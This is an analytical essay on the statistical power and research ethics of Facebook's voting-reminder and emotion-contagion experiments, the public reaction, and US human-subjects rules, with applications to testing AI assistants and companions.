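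The 2010 control group had 613,096 members, but the turnout comparison included only those matched to voting records. If they matched at the same rate as everyone else, about 63,000 remained. At 50 percent turnout, comparing them with the 6.2 million matched users in the treatment group gives a standard error of about 0.20 percentage points. Even an infinitely large treatment group would barely reduce this error, because the size of the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison.

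The published standard error of 0.17 is slightly smaller than the 0.20 from this rough calculation. With a standard error of 0.17, the study had about 63 percent power to detect a true effect of 0.39 points. With 0.20, it would have had about 50 percent power, and the result would be right at the threshold of significance.

A study with low power is likely to miss a real effect, and it tends to overestimate the effects it does find. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this overestimation a Type M error, for magnitude. Suppose the true effect in 2010 was 0.2 points and the standard error was also 0.2. The study would then have had only a 17 percent chance of a significant result, which would have required an estimate of at least 0.39 points. Significant estimates would average about 0.5 points, or 2.5 times the true effect. The 2010 result could therefore reflect a real effect but considerably exaggerate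 its size.

Andrew Gelman, one of those two statisticians, had raised a similar worry with National Geographic in 2012. He thought the effects of friends were so close to zero that they might not appear in another study.

Withholding the reminder from another 1 percent of Facebook's users would have given the study about 132,000 matched controls, roughly twice as many as it had, and raised its power to 80 percent. Dividing users into three equal groups would have cut the standard error to about 0.05 points, but two thirds of users would then have missed the version that seemed to work.

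### The 2012 repeat

Facebook and the researchers ran the experiment again on the day of the 2012 presidential election. They expected a smaller effect, because campaigns spend more in presidential years and fewer people are left to persuade. Jones and colleagues also wanted to separate two parts of the reminder that had appeared together in 2010: the banner at the top of the page, with the button and the friends' faces, and the messages lower in the news feed reporting that particular friends had voted.

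The researchers assigned 96 percent of users to both the banner and the feed messages, 2 percent to the banner alone, 1 percent to the feed messages alone, and 1 percent to neither. Because Facebook had grown, they could match many more people to the records of the same 13 states.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched users | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Matched users with no reminder | About 63,000 | 150,139 |
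| Direct effect on users who logged in | 0.39 points | 0.35 points |
| Close friends | Top 20 percent by interaction | Top 10 percent by interaction |
| Effect per close friend | 0.224 points | 0.10 points |
| Estimated direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated votes through friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The 2012 figure of 0.35 is derived from the effect of 0.24 points on all matched users, which itself depends on a choice in the analysis. Turnout was 74.08 percent among those who received both parts and 73.91 percent among those who received neither, a difference of 0.17 points that was not significant (95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.40).

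When the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Adjusting for past behavior is good practice, and it corrects for any chance excess of regular voters in the small control group. But the adjustment hardly narrowed the interval. The result became significant mainly because the estimate rose, so it is less secure than it looks.

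The two experiments together are more convincing than either one alone. The average of their estimates, 0.39 and 0.35 percentage points, weighted by precision, is about 0.37 with a standard error of about 0.12, and a result like that would be hard to explain by chance. The reminder probably raised turnout by a few votes per thousand users who logged in.

The evidence on friends also improved in 2012. The researchers included each person's own treatment in the analysis, which corrected the flaw of 2010, according to a later review, *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020). The effect per close friend was less than half as large as before, but it still fell outside the range of 99 percent of the shuffles. Only the banner, not the feed messages, had a detectable effect on friends. Some spillover is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The researchers estimated nearly five indirect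 votes for every direct one in 2010 and only two in 2012.

### Who gains from higher turnout

A company that can raise turnout could choose whose turnout to raise. *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, by the legal scholar Zittrain (2014), describes a hypothetical Facebook owner who prefers one candidate, infers users' politics from their "likes", and has the company show the voting reminder only to that candidate's likely supporters. Each reminder would be harmless and truthful, and the users with the most reason to complain would never learn that they had been left out.

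Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. The danger is plausible in very close elections. If a reminder raises turnout by 0.35 percentage points, a company would need to remind roughly 150,000 supporters of one candidate to vote to gain that candidate 537 votes, the margin that decided Florida in 2000.

Walsh (2019), in *Experiments in Social Media*, argued that even a randomly assigned reminder can change an election result, because Facebook's users are not a random sample of voters. In 2010, two districts of the Vermont House of Representatives were decided by a single vote, and in both a female Democrat beat a male Republican. If, as Walsh supposed, Facebook's users in Vermont were younger and more often female than other voters, and young women leaned towards the Democrats, the reminder could have supplied the winning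 vote.

The chance that the reminder changed the result in any particular district is small. If 1,000 residents saw it, it would add about four votes directly, and if these split 60 to 40, the favored candidate would gain a net of less than one vote. But thousands of elections took place that day, so the reminder quite possibly changed a result somewhere.

The main reply is that the reminder was nonpartisan and encouraged something most people regard as a civic duty. Walsh quotes a Facebook executive as saying that the company had always run these tests "in a neutral manner". According to the university's press release, the researchers found no difference in effect between self-described liberals and conservatives. This is weak evidence that the effect on turnout was neutral, because the control group was so small. Even if every matched user had stated a political position, only a difference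 of around 0.7 or 0.8 points, about twice the whole effect, would have been significant.

Neutral assignment addresses Zittrain's worry about deliberate targeting but not Walsh's objection, since a reminder that works equally well on everyone still brings more votes to the side with more supporters on Facebook. The same is true of any voter drive that reaches some groups more than others, such as one on a university campus, and few people object to those. But Facebook reaches more people, and outsiders can't see who received the reminder.

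The researchers have a stronger defense for the experiment itself. Facebook had posted reminders in earlier elections and would presumably have shown this one to everybody. If so, the experiment changed the election only by withholding the faces from 2 percent of users, which reduced direct votes by about 1,200 nationwide, by the researchers' own method. The objection applies better to the company's freedom to decide who gets a reminder. Without the experiments, people outside Facebook would have had little idea how much those decisions could affect voting.

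Still, the review process seems to have overlooked the study's possible effect on the election. Walsh obtained the application that Fowler submitted in July 2010, in which Fowler asked the review board to waive consent. Fowler described the study as minimal risk because the primary concern was loss of confidentiality, and the board agreed. Walsh argued that a possible change in an election result should also have counted as a risk. He suggested that a board could require researchers to balance the demographics of the people reached and to email every participant a summary afterwards. Users could at least see the reminder, which may help explain why this study caused less anger than the emotion experiment.

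Zittrain thought a new law would be unwise because of the First Amendment. He proposed instead that companies accept duties like those of doctors and lawyers. The companies would promise never to personalize content to serve their own ideological goals, and might have to keep records that auditors could check.

An AI assistant could likewise encourage some users to vote and not others, in conversations that nobody else sees. Campaigns already use AI to contact selected voters, though more openly. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that in the state's 2026 Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor used a chatbot to text voters identified as undecided. The message identified its sender as a virtual assistant and named the candidate, so recipients could judge its purpose. A user who receives an ordinary reminder to vote from a general-purpose assistant would not have that information.

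### Planning a test of an AI assistant

The company in the ballot-measure example could check turnout as the Facebook researchers did, but voting records do not show who voted yes. Official results do show how many people in each precinct voted yes. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* describes experiments in which researchers planted lawn signs in randomly selected precincts and compared the votes. An AI company that knew where its users lived could similarly give every user in some precincts one version of its assistant.

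The effect would probably be too small to detect. The central estimate in the previous section was a change of 0.05 percentage points in the yes vote. If otherwise similar precincts typically differ by 3 points, detecting that change would take about 56,000 precincts per group, far more than any state has.

The company would therefore have to ask users how they voted. Inaccurate answers matter most when the treatment itself changes what people report, as the friends' faces did with the "I Voted" button. As a partial check, the company could also ask users whether they voted and, with their permission, compare their answers with turnout records. If one group exaggerates its turnout more than the other, its answers about the ballot measure are suspect too.

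The company needs far fewer people if it assigns only users who ask about the measure. In the earlier example, the effect among these users is 2 votes in every 100, so the sample-size formula gives about 9,800 people per group. If the company assigns all users, the effect is diluted to 0.1 percentage points and each group needs about 3.9 million people.

*Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014), which describes the software behind the 2012 experiment, also recommends recording who reaches the changed part of a service. This works only if the treatment doesn't affect who gets there. The phone notifications in 2012 did affect this, and an AI company would create the same problem if one version of its assistant encouraged people to ask about the election.

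Spillover is harder to plan for, because an AI company usually doesn't know who its users' friends are. People may repeat an assistant's answer at dinner or paste it into a group chat. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (Taylor and Eckles, 2017) describes a two-stage design that could help. The company would randomly choose what share of users to treat in each town, perhaps 10 percent in some and 90 percent in others, and then randomly choose which users to treat. If untreated users in the heavily treated towns voted differently from untreated users in the lightly treated towns, that would be evidence of spillover.

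Assigning whole groups, such as towns, to the same condition works best when most friendships stay within the groups. That is hard to arrange online. Taylor and Eckles report that even an advanced method for dividing Facebook's network into 1,000 clusters left more than 40 percent of friendships crossing between clusters. Assigning towns also requires a larger study than assigning individuals, because people in the same town tend to vote alike.

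Finally, the company has to decide how to divide its users. Equal groups give the most precision for a given number of people, but the company may want to expose fewer users to a version that could mislead them. Comparing 10,000 treated users with 100,000 untreated users is about as precise as comparing two groups of 18,000. Adding more untreated users helps little, because even an unlimited number would only match the precision of two groups of 20,000.

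## Measuring a state of mind: the Facebook emotion experiment and the public reaction

Researchers can check public records to see who voted, but they have no comparable record of how people feel. In a 2012 experiment, Facebook's researchers tested whether friends' posts affect a user's mood by counting the positive and negative words in the user's later posts. The main results had much stronger statistical support than those of the voting experiments, but it is still unclear whether anyone's mood changed. Unlike the voting experiments, this one caused an outcry when its results were published in 2014.

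### Filtering the news feed

Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, ran the experiment and wrote it up with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. He later explained his reasons in a Facebook post, which SmartCompany reprinted in full. Many people worried that seeing friends' happy posts made users feel bad or left out, and Facebook also worried that gloomy posts might drive users away.

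Even before the experiment, Facebook showed users only about 300 of the roughly 1,500 items typically available for their feeds when they logged in, according to *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014). *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how researchers changed this selection from 11 to 18 January 2012 for 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) labeled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. By this test, 46.8 percent of posts were positive and 22.4 percent negative.

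Two experiments ran side by side, one removing positive posts and the other removing negative posts. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software left out each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, set by the user's ID number. An omitted post could still appear the next time the feed loaded, and it always remained on the page of the friend who wrote it. The experiments did not affect private messages.

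Kramer wrote in 2014 that the researchers had "very minimally" reduced the priority of a small percentage of content. This is fair for users with the lowest probability of losing posts, but a user with a 90 percent probability of losing each positive post would have lost about 42 percent of all posts in a typical view of their feed.

Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds were missing a similar share of posts, chosen at random. A user who loses 10 percent of positive posts loses 4.68 percent of the whole feed, so a suitable control user loses 4.68 percent of all posts at random. For negative posts, the figure is 2.24 percent. The researchers needed these controls to separate the effect of losing emotional posts from the effect of losing posts of any kind.

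### Small changes in wording

The researchers measured the percentage of positive and negative words in each person's own status updates during the week. Their analysis covered about 620,000 people who posted at least once. These people wrote more than 3 million posts containing 122 million words, or about five posts and 200 words each.

| Posts removed | Words counted | Change (percentage points) | t | Printed d | 2t/√N |
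|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The largest change was a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words, or one fewer per thousand words written. The average person wrote about 200 words that week, so this comes to one fewer positive word for every five people. Yarkoni (2014, *In defense of Facebook*) compared this effect to a treatment that makes American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average.

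The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7 percent as many words as they otherwise would have, a drop of six or seven words per person. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 99.7 percent as many. This matters commercially because Facebook depends on people posting, and Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, considered it one of the study's most interesting results.

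The smaller of these two drops may be due to chance. The researchers used a Poisson regression, which in its basic form assumes that users' weekly totals typically differ from an average of 200 words by only about 14. Real totals surely vary far more. If their standard deviation were 300 words, the difference between the averages of two groups of 155,000 people would have a standard error of about one word. That would be small enough to clearly detect a drop of six or seven words, but too large to detect a drop of 0.6 words.

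### Checking the printed numbers

A reader can check the paper's effect sizes with a short calculation. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individuals, while t is the same difference divided by its standard error. For two groups of equal size with N people in total, the standard error is twice the standard deviation divided by √N, which gives:

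d = 2t ÷ √N

Papers often print the degrees of freedom in brackets after t, and in a comparison of two groups this number is N − 2. It is 310,044 for the experiment that removed positive posts, so N is 310,046 and √N is about 557. The rise in negative words had a t of 2.71, so d should be 2 × 2.71 ÷ 557, or about 0.01. The paper gives 0.001, probably because of a misplaced zero. The formula is only approximate because the researchers gave more weight to people who lost more posts, but it reproduces the paper's other three values of d.

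The paper has a similar slip in one P value, the probability of a result at least this large if the treatment had no effect. It reports P < 0.003 for the rise in positive words, but a t statistic of 2.19 in a sample this large gives a P of about 0.03.

Neither error affects the two main results, whose t values are above 5. But Kramer and colleagues used the figure 0.001 to argue that even an effect that small would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's scale, and Meyer repeated the figure. The smallest of the four effects was about eight times that size. The corrected P value also makes the rise in positive words the least certain result. A standard correction for running four tests would require a P below 0.0125.

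Kramer's apology also inaccurately described the impact as the smallest the researchers could statistically detect. An effect size (d) of about 0.007 would have been enough for a significant result, and the main effects were nearly three times as large.

### Whether anyone's mood changed

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions on Facebook influence our own moods. Their data show only that people's choice of words changed slightly.

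Counting words is a crude way to measure emotion. John Grohol, the founder of the website Psych Central, told readers that LIWC was better suited to novels and essays than to short posts. LIWC would find a positive word in "I am not happy", for example. PsyPost's *Facebook emotions can be viral but aren’t very contagious* gave the similar example of "I would love you to be quiet".

Such mistakes probably do not explain the results, because they should be about equally common in the treatment and control groups. They would mainly add noise, making a real effect harder to detect. The Conversation suggested a more serious possibility, that users copied and pasted bits of text. If people sometimes repost a friend's cheerful message, removing cheerful messages from their feeds gives them fewer to repost, even if their mood hasn't changed.

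The researchers noted that LIWC scores had correlated with measures of well-being in earlier work. But Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that one such study had an average of 244 status updates per person, while the emotion experiment had about five. In his 2016 critique, Panger argued that the dispute over consent had distracted people from the experiment's poor design, which did not settle whether Facebook harmed its users' well-being.

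People also choose what to post with an audience in mind. Yarkoni imagined a user who is about to describe a wonderful day at the beach and then sees that an acquaintance's father has died. The user may drop the cheerful post out of tact without feeling any sadder.

Holding back posts in this way could account for both changes in word use among users who lost positive posts, even if they didn't change the wording of anything they did post. These users wrote 3.3 percent fewer words. Suppose the missing text would have been mildly cheerful, with 6.5 percent positive and 0.4 percent negative words, compared with 3.6 and 1.6 percent across all posts. Losing it would lower the share of positive words by 0.1 points and raise the share of negative words by 0.04 points, which is what the researchers observed. This explanation does not work for the users who lost negative posts, because they wrote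 only 0.3 percent fewer words, and about a quarter of those missing words would have to be negative for it to work.

Another possibility is that people pick up the tone of what they read without feeling the emotion. Kramer and colleagues replied that imitation may have contributed but could not explain the whole effect. When the software removed negative posts, users wrote more positive words, although they seemed to have no extra positive posts to imitate.

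Panger found a flaw in this reply. On average, a feed of 100 posts contains 46.8 positive, 22.4 negative and 30.8 neutral posts. If the software removes half of the positive posts, 76.6 posts remain, and the negative share rises from 22 to 29 percent. In the control group, which loses the same number of posts at random, the negative share stays at 22 percent. The treated users saw relatively more negative posts and could have been imitating them. Removing negative posts raises the share of positive ones in the same way.

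This calculation assumes that no post is both positive and negative. Kramer told Panger by email that he did not know how many posts were both. If there were enough mixed posts, removing posts with one emotion would not increase the share of the other. Regardless of the number of mixed posts, the researchers' reply to the mimicry objection is weak because the example they gave is the result with the corrected P value of 0.03.

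The researchers also considered whether users were responding to their friends' news rather than to the emotions in it. Bad news usually provokes a stronger reaction than good news, so if users were responding to the news, the researchers would have expected negative posts to have the larger effect. The effects of positive and negative posts were about the same size, which is some evidence against a simple reaction to news but does not rule out tact or mimicry.

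Word counts were especially unsuited to studying the worry that had prompted the research. Someone who feels left out by friends' holiday photographs may respond by posting something cheerful. Word counts would record this as happiness spreading, even though the user felt worse.

Asking people how they feel would be more direct. Panger suggested using phone notifications to ask for mood reports throughout the day, including when people are not on Facebook. Many users would ignore the questions, but those who answered would not be writing for their friends.

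Researchers can also study the spread of emotional language without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* proposes a method based on instrumental variables, outside influences that change what friends post without directly affecting the user. Bad weather in a friend's city could be one. A study that used this method but counted words would still not measure mood.

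### The outcry of June 2014

The paper appeared online on 2 June 2014 and had caused a scandal by the last weekend of the month. Goel quoted the technology analyst Brian Blau, who thought that Facebook had broken no law but that psychological testing "crosses the line". Lauren Weinstein, a privacy activist, wondered on Twitter whether the experiment had killed anyone, given how many depressed people use Facebook. Others urged users to leave the site and employees to quit their jobs.

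Even Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for the journal, told The Atlantic that she was "a little creeped out". The law professor James Grimmelmann objected that Facebook labels its advertisements but did not tell users about the changes to their feeds. Meyer reported that Forbes had found no mention of research in the data-use policy in force during the experiment, and Facebook added the word four months later.

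Kramer apologized on 29 June for how the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. He said he had never meant to upset anyone and that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety.

Yarkoni defended the experiment, arguing that Facebook had always chosen what appeared in the feed and that scientific research was a better reason to change it than the usual one, increasing revenue. He also denied that removing emotional posts amounted to manipulating emotions, since the researchers had added nothing upsetting. This argument is weaker if Panger is right that removing positive posts made the feed proportionally more negative.

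Yarkoni mainly warned that criticism would not stop companies from experimenting and would only discourage them from publishing the results. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* reports that a group of ethicists also feared a chilling effect on research. Platforms now rarely disclose their experiments, but they might have been just as secretive without the outcry. Yarkoni's warning also doesn't justify skipping consent, because a company could ask users for consent and still publish the results.

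### What people objected to

Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analyzed 2,790 public comments on 20 news articles about the experiment. One group of commenters was shocked to learn that Facebook experimented on users at all. They compared themselves to lab rats and wondered what other tests were under way. Users had no way to find out whether they had been part of the emotion experiment, and one of its researchers received hundreds of emails, many from people asking if they had been.

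Other commenters worried about manipulation. Many apparently had not known that Facebook selected and ordered the posts in the feed, so they were upset about the feed itself as well as the experiment. This weakens Yarkoni's suggestion that most people already understood that Facebook shaped what they saw. Some commenters feared missing a friend's good news or call for help, and others imagined a company controlling elections through people's moods.

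A third set of comments came from people who already distrusted Facebook and blamed its users for being naive. Many of these commenters did not use Facebook. Others saw nothing wrong with the experiment, often because they considered such tests normal business practice.

Hallinan and colleagues found that commenters rarely weighed the study's possible benefits, even when they defended it. People who comment on news articles are not typical of the public, so the analysis is better evidence of what objections people raised than of how common each one was. Hallinan and colleagues also cite a poll of Guardian readers in which 84 percent of respondents said they had lost trust in Facebook, but those respondents are not typical of the public either.

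*Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern* (Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, 2014) reports a survey that gives a better idea of which features of the experiment mattered. From 2 to 4 July 2014, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo paid 3,539 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read descriptions of experiments and say whether the researchers should be allowed to go ahead. Each respondent read one of ten descriptions of the emotion experiment, chosen at random. The table covers nine of the ten and includes only respondents who had not heard of the real experiment, about 200 per description.

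| Version of the experiment | Share who said it should not go ahead |
|---|---|
| Hides positive or negative posts, as in reality | 24% |
| Hides only positive posts | 31% |
| Hides only negative posts | 26% |
| Does not mention a possible benefit to users | 25% |
| Promises not to use the results for advertising | 32% |
| Adds positive or negative posts instead of hiding any | 17% |
| Adds only positive posts | 14% |
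| Run by "a social network" | 19% |
| Run by Twitter | 16% |

With groups this small, most of the differences could be due to chance. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the version that added positive posts differed significantly from the original. That difference was significant when they took account of milder answers such as "Yes, but with caution", but not when they compared only the share who said no.

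Among respondents who had already heard of the real experiment and read the accurate description, 46 percent said it should not go ahead. News coverage may have influenced them, or they may have known that Facebook had not asked for consent, which the description left out. People inclined to disapprove of research may also have been more likely to follow the story. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because respondents who had heard of the experiment and those who had not differed much less in their opinions of the other experiments in the survey.

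People who had not already heard of the Facebook study disapproved of it about as much as they disapproved of two earlier experiments that universities had approved. In one, researchers sent students fake emails to trick them into revealing their passwords. In the other, researchers redirected people who clicked on spam to an imitation shop. So people who learned of the emotion experiment from a short, neutral description did not find it unusually objectionable.

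### Why the voting experiment caused less anger

The voting and emotion experiments had much in common. Facebook ran both without asking for specific consent, and Kramer was an author of both papers. They differed in several ways that could explain the public's reaction:

| | Voting experiment of 2010 | Emotion experiment of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see whether a reminder raises turnout and spreads among friends | To see whether emotions spread through posts |
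| Direction of influence | Towards voting | Towards more cheerful or gloomier posts, depending on the group |
| Visibility to users | A banner at the top of the page | No visible sign |
| Benefit | Higher turnout | Possible improvements to the feed |
| Sensitivity | A civic act | Personal feelings |
| Outcome | Turnout in public records | Words in users' own posts |
| Publication | September 2012 | June 2014 |

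The direction of influence probably mattered. The voting reminder encouraged something most people approve of, while the emotion experiment made some users' feeds gloomier. Hallinan and colleagues found that commenters paid much more attention to these users than to those whose feeds became happier. The survey results fit this explanation, since respondents were most comfortable with the version that added only positive posts. But that version both added posts instead of hiding them and left out negative ones, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

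Secrecy and the subject of emotion may also explain the reaction. Both come up repeatedly in the comments, and some commenters saw an attempt to alter their feelings as an attack on who they were. The voting banner, by contrast, was visible. Smithsonian magazine's *How A Facebook Experiment Increased Real World Election Turnout* reported that Facebook had tailored the banner without users' knowledge, but the headline was about turnout. Nobody has compared a visible and a hidden version of the same experiment, so it is unknown how much secrecy affects the reaction.

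The evidence on purpose and benefit is weaker. In the survey, leaving out either the possible benefit to users or the plan to publish the results made almost no difference. However, the benefit it described was a vague hope of protecting vulnerable users' moods. People may respond differently to a benefit they already value, such as more people voting.

The choice of outcome probably does not explain the anger. The voting experiment was in one respect more intrusive, because it linked Facebook accounts to outside records, while the emotion experiment used only what people had written on Facebook. If people had mainly objected to intrusive data collection, the voting experiment should have caused the greater outcry.

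Timing is a largely speculative explanation. Between the two publications, Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance by the US government, and one Twitter user quoted by Meyer linked the emotion experiment to those revelations. Facebook's reputation may also have suffered in those years. But Zittrain published his warning about the voting reminder on 1 June 2014, one day before the emotion paper appeared, and only the emotion paper became a scandal. This suggests that timing was not the whole explanation, although a hypothetical abuse is less likely to cause outrage than an experiment that has already happened.

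The paper's wording may have made the public reaction worse. According to its summary, people came to experience others' emotions "without their awareness", a more alarming claim than the data support. A statement that users wrote one fewer positive word per thousand might have attracted less attention. Kramer's apology for how the paper described the research suggests he saw the problem, but there is no direct evidence of how readers would have reacted to a different description.

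### Where tests of AI companions and persuaders would fall

An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to as a friend or partner. Suppose its developer wants to know whether a warm manner improves users' moods, and secretly gives half of them a colder version. This test shares most of the features that seem to have angered people about the emotion experiment. The change is hidden, it concerns people's feelings, and it may make some of them sadder. The test is also more personal, because a companion's replies are addressed to the user alone, whereas Facebook withheld posts that friends had written for a general audience.

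The developer could reduce the likely objection by giving the control group the usual version and the other group a warmer one. The survey suggests that people mind added kindness less than withheld kindness, though a very warm companion could have drawbacks, such as encouraging users to rely on it too much.

The ballot-measure example is probably also closer to the emotion experiment than to the voting experiment, even though it involves an election. The 2010 reminder encouraged people to vote for anyone they liked. An assistant's answer might move users towards yes or no, and they would not know that other people were getting a different answer. A clearly labeled reminder to vote, or a link to the official voter guide, would be much closer to what Facebook did in 2010.

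Mood would also be hard to measure in a test of an AI companion. Counting happy words in users' messages would be even less convincing than it was on Facebook, because people may match the tone of whoever they are talking to. The developer would have to ask users how they feel, preferably some time after the conversation.

Detecting small effects therefore requires many participants. For a mood rating, the sample-size formula used for turnout becomes 7.84 × 2 ÷ d², where d is Cohen's d. An effect of 0.02, as in Facebook's experiment, requires about 39,000 answers per group, and if only one user in ten answers, the developer has to assign 390,000 people to each group. An effect of 0.2 requires only about 390 answers per group, which a study of consenting paid volunteers could easily supply. A secret test on hundreds of thousands of users would therefore be necessary only for average effects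 too small for most individuals to notice, though a few people can be seriously affected even when the average effect is small.

Before running any such test, the developer could survey people about it, as Schechter and Bravo-Lillo recommend. They once reconsidered an already approved study of their own after a survey of this kind. They also compared survey responses about a real experiment on security warnings with the opinions of its participants. Seven percent of survey respondents said the experiment should not go ahead, compared with 3 to 8 percent of participants, but the participants had signed a consent form. A developer that plans to test a companion in secret should say so in the survey. The 2014 survey's descriptions did not mention the lack of consent, so its results could not have predicted how people would react to it.

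## Working out which rules apply: the Common Rule, its gaps and European law

In the United States, whether an experiment is legal depends mostly on who funds and conducts it, so a hidden test may need a review board's approval at a university but no approval at a company. In the European Union, it depends more on what data the researchers use and what the AI system is for.

### Five questions under the Common Rule

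HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains the rule as it stands after its last major revision. A reviewer can apply it by asking five questions in order:

1. Is it research? The rule covers systematic investigations "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two buttons only to choose one for its own site is probably not doing research in this sense. A project that serves some other purpose as well can still be research.
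2. Does it involve human subjects? These include living people about whom a researcher obtains information through an intervention, such as a change to "the subject's environment" for research purposes. Filtering a news feed or altering a chatbot's answers fits this description.
3. Does the rule bind the institution? The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and it applies to each institution "engaged" in that research.
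4. Is the study exempt? Some low-risk studies don't need full review.
5. Can a review board waive consent? If not, the researchers have to ask each participant.

The rule does not define "engaged". Under 2008 guidance from HHS's Office for Human Research Protections, an institution is generally engaged if its staff intervene or interact with the subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent. An institution that receives a federal grant for the study is engaged even if others do all the work.

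The exemption most relevant to chatbots is for benign behavioral interventions. These must be "brief in duration, harmless, painless, not physically invasive", and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is one of the rule's examples. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on human research, explains that the exemption is for studies in which board review would add little protection.

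Only adults who agree beforehand can take part in an exempt study of this kind. Researchers may mislead participants about its purpose only if they have agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware. The researchers must also either record the answers in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, collect only answers that would do no damage if disclosed, or have a board check their privacy protections. Many of the paid studies of AI persuasion could probably meet these conditions, but a secret test on a company's users could not, because the users have not agreed to take part.

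For a study that is not exempt, a board may waive consent under the general provision if it finds that all of these conditions hold:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
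- The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give participants more information afterwards.

A board can instead alter consent, for example by letting researchers leave out the study's exact purpose. Under the current text, however, researchers with an altered procedure must still tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. A full waiver removes every consent requirement, so a board may find it easier to grant one than to approve partial disclosure.

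### Cornell's ruling on the emotion experiment

The 2012 emotion experiment was almost certainly research on human subjects, because it changed people's feeds, collected data on their posts and produced a scientific paper. Facebook may also have had commercial reasons for running it, but it would still be research. The outcome therefore depended on the third question, whether the rule bound Cornell.

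Cornell's review board treated the experiment as Facebook's internal work and declined to review it. *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (Schroeder, 2016) quotes the university's later explanation that its researchers' role was "limited to initial discussions and collaboration with Facebook" and to analyzing the results. The published paper, however, credits all three authors with designing the research and only Facebook's Adam Kramer with running the experiment and analyzing the data.

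Under the 2008 guidance, the board's conclusion is easier to defend than the reason it gave. Designing a study and writing it up do not normally make an institution engaged in the research. According to the paper, software counted the emotional words, so the researchers saw none of the users' posts. If the Cornell researchers received only totals, Cornell may not have been engaged, even though they helped design the experiment.

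Even a university engaged in the study might have had no federal duty to review it. Universities promise to follow the Common Rule in a document called an assurance, and in 2014 they could make this promise for all their research or only for federally funded research. The law professor James Grimmelmann (2014), in *Three Letters About the Facebook Study*, first assumed that Cornell had made the broader promise. He then learned that its latest assurance covered only federally funded work, and Cornell has said that the experiment had no outside funding. Grimmelmann replied that this affected the federal office's jurisdiction but did not improve the board's reasoning.

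The journal's rules were stricter than the law. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* requires the studies it publishes to follow the Common Rule, whoever funds them. Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry asked the journal to retract the paper because the study had neither informed consent nor a substantive review.

The journal had already published its expression of concern about consent and did not retract the paper. In that notice, Verma wrote that the Common Rule did not stop the authors from using data Facebook had collected, and that the editors had considered publication appropriate given what the authors told them.

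If researchers may use any data that a company collected when it had no legal duty to follow the Common Rule, the journal's policy does little to protect the people in company experiments.

### Whether the partnership laundered the research

Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls it "IRB laundering" when a regulated institution outsources enough work to an unregulated one to evade review and consent. The term was already in use during the 2014 outcry, when the blog of Princeton's technology policy center warned that academics could avoid review by working with companies whose own checks were looser (Princeton CITP, 2014).

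In this argument's favor, a person whose feed loses its cheerful posts faces the same risk whether a professor or a Facebook employee runs the software. If designing an experiment never triggers review, a university team can plan one that its own board would reject and have the company carry it out.

However, Facebook could have run the same experiment without Cornell, so requiring review whenever an academic advises a company might lead companies to stop working with academics. Outsiders would then learn even less.

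The voting experiment weakens this reply, because Facebook ran that one too and the University of California, San Diego's board still reviewed its design, so review did not prevent the partnership. There is no good evidence that the Cornell researchers set up their collaboration to avoid review, so "laundering" may be unfair to them. But Grimmelmann is right about the gap, which a university could close for its own staff by reviewing any experiment they help design.

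### The argument from Maryland law

Maryland removed the funding limit in 2002. Under Maryland Code's *§ 13-2002*, anyone who conducts research on a human subject must follow the federal regulations, even if those regulations would not otherwise apply. The Maryland Attorney General describes the law as covering all research conducted in the state, regardless of who pays for it.

In 2014 Grimmelmann and Henry asked Douglas Gansler, then Maryland's attorney general, to act against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid had admitted deliberately giving some users false information about how compatible they were with potential dates. In their letter, quoted by MediaPost, the professors accused both companies of "blatant violation of Maryland law". According to CBS News, Gansler said he would review the complaint. No court appears to have ruled on the argument.

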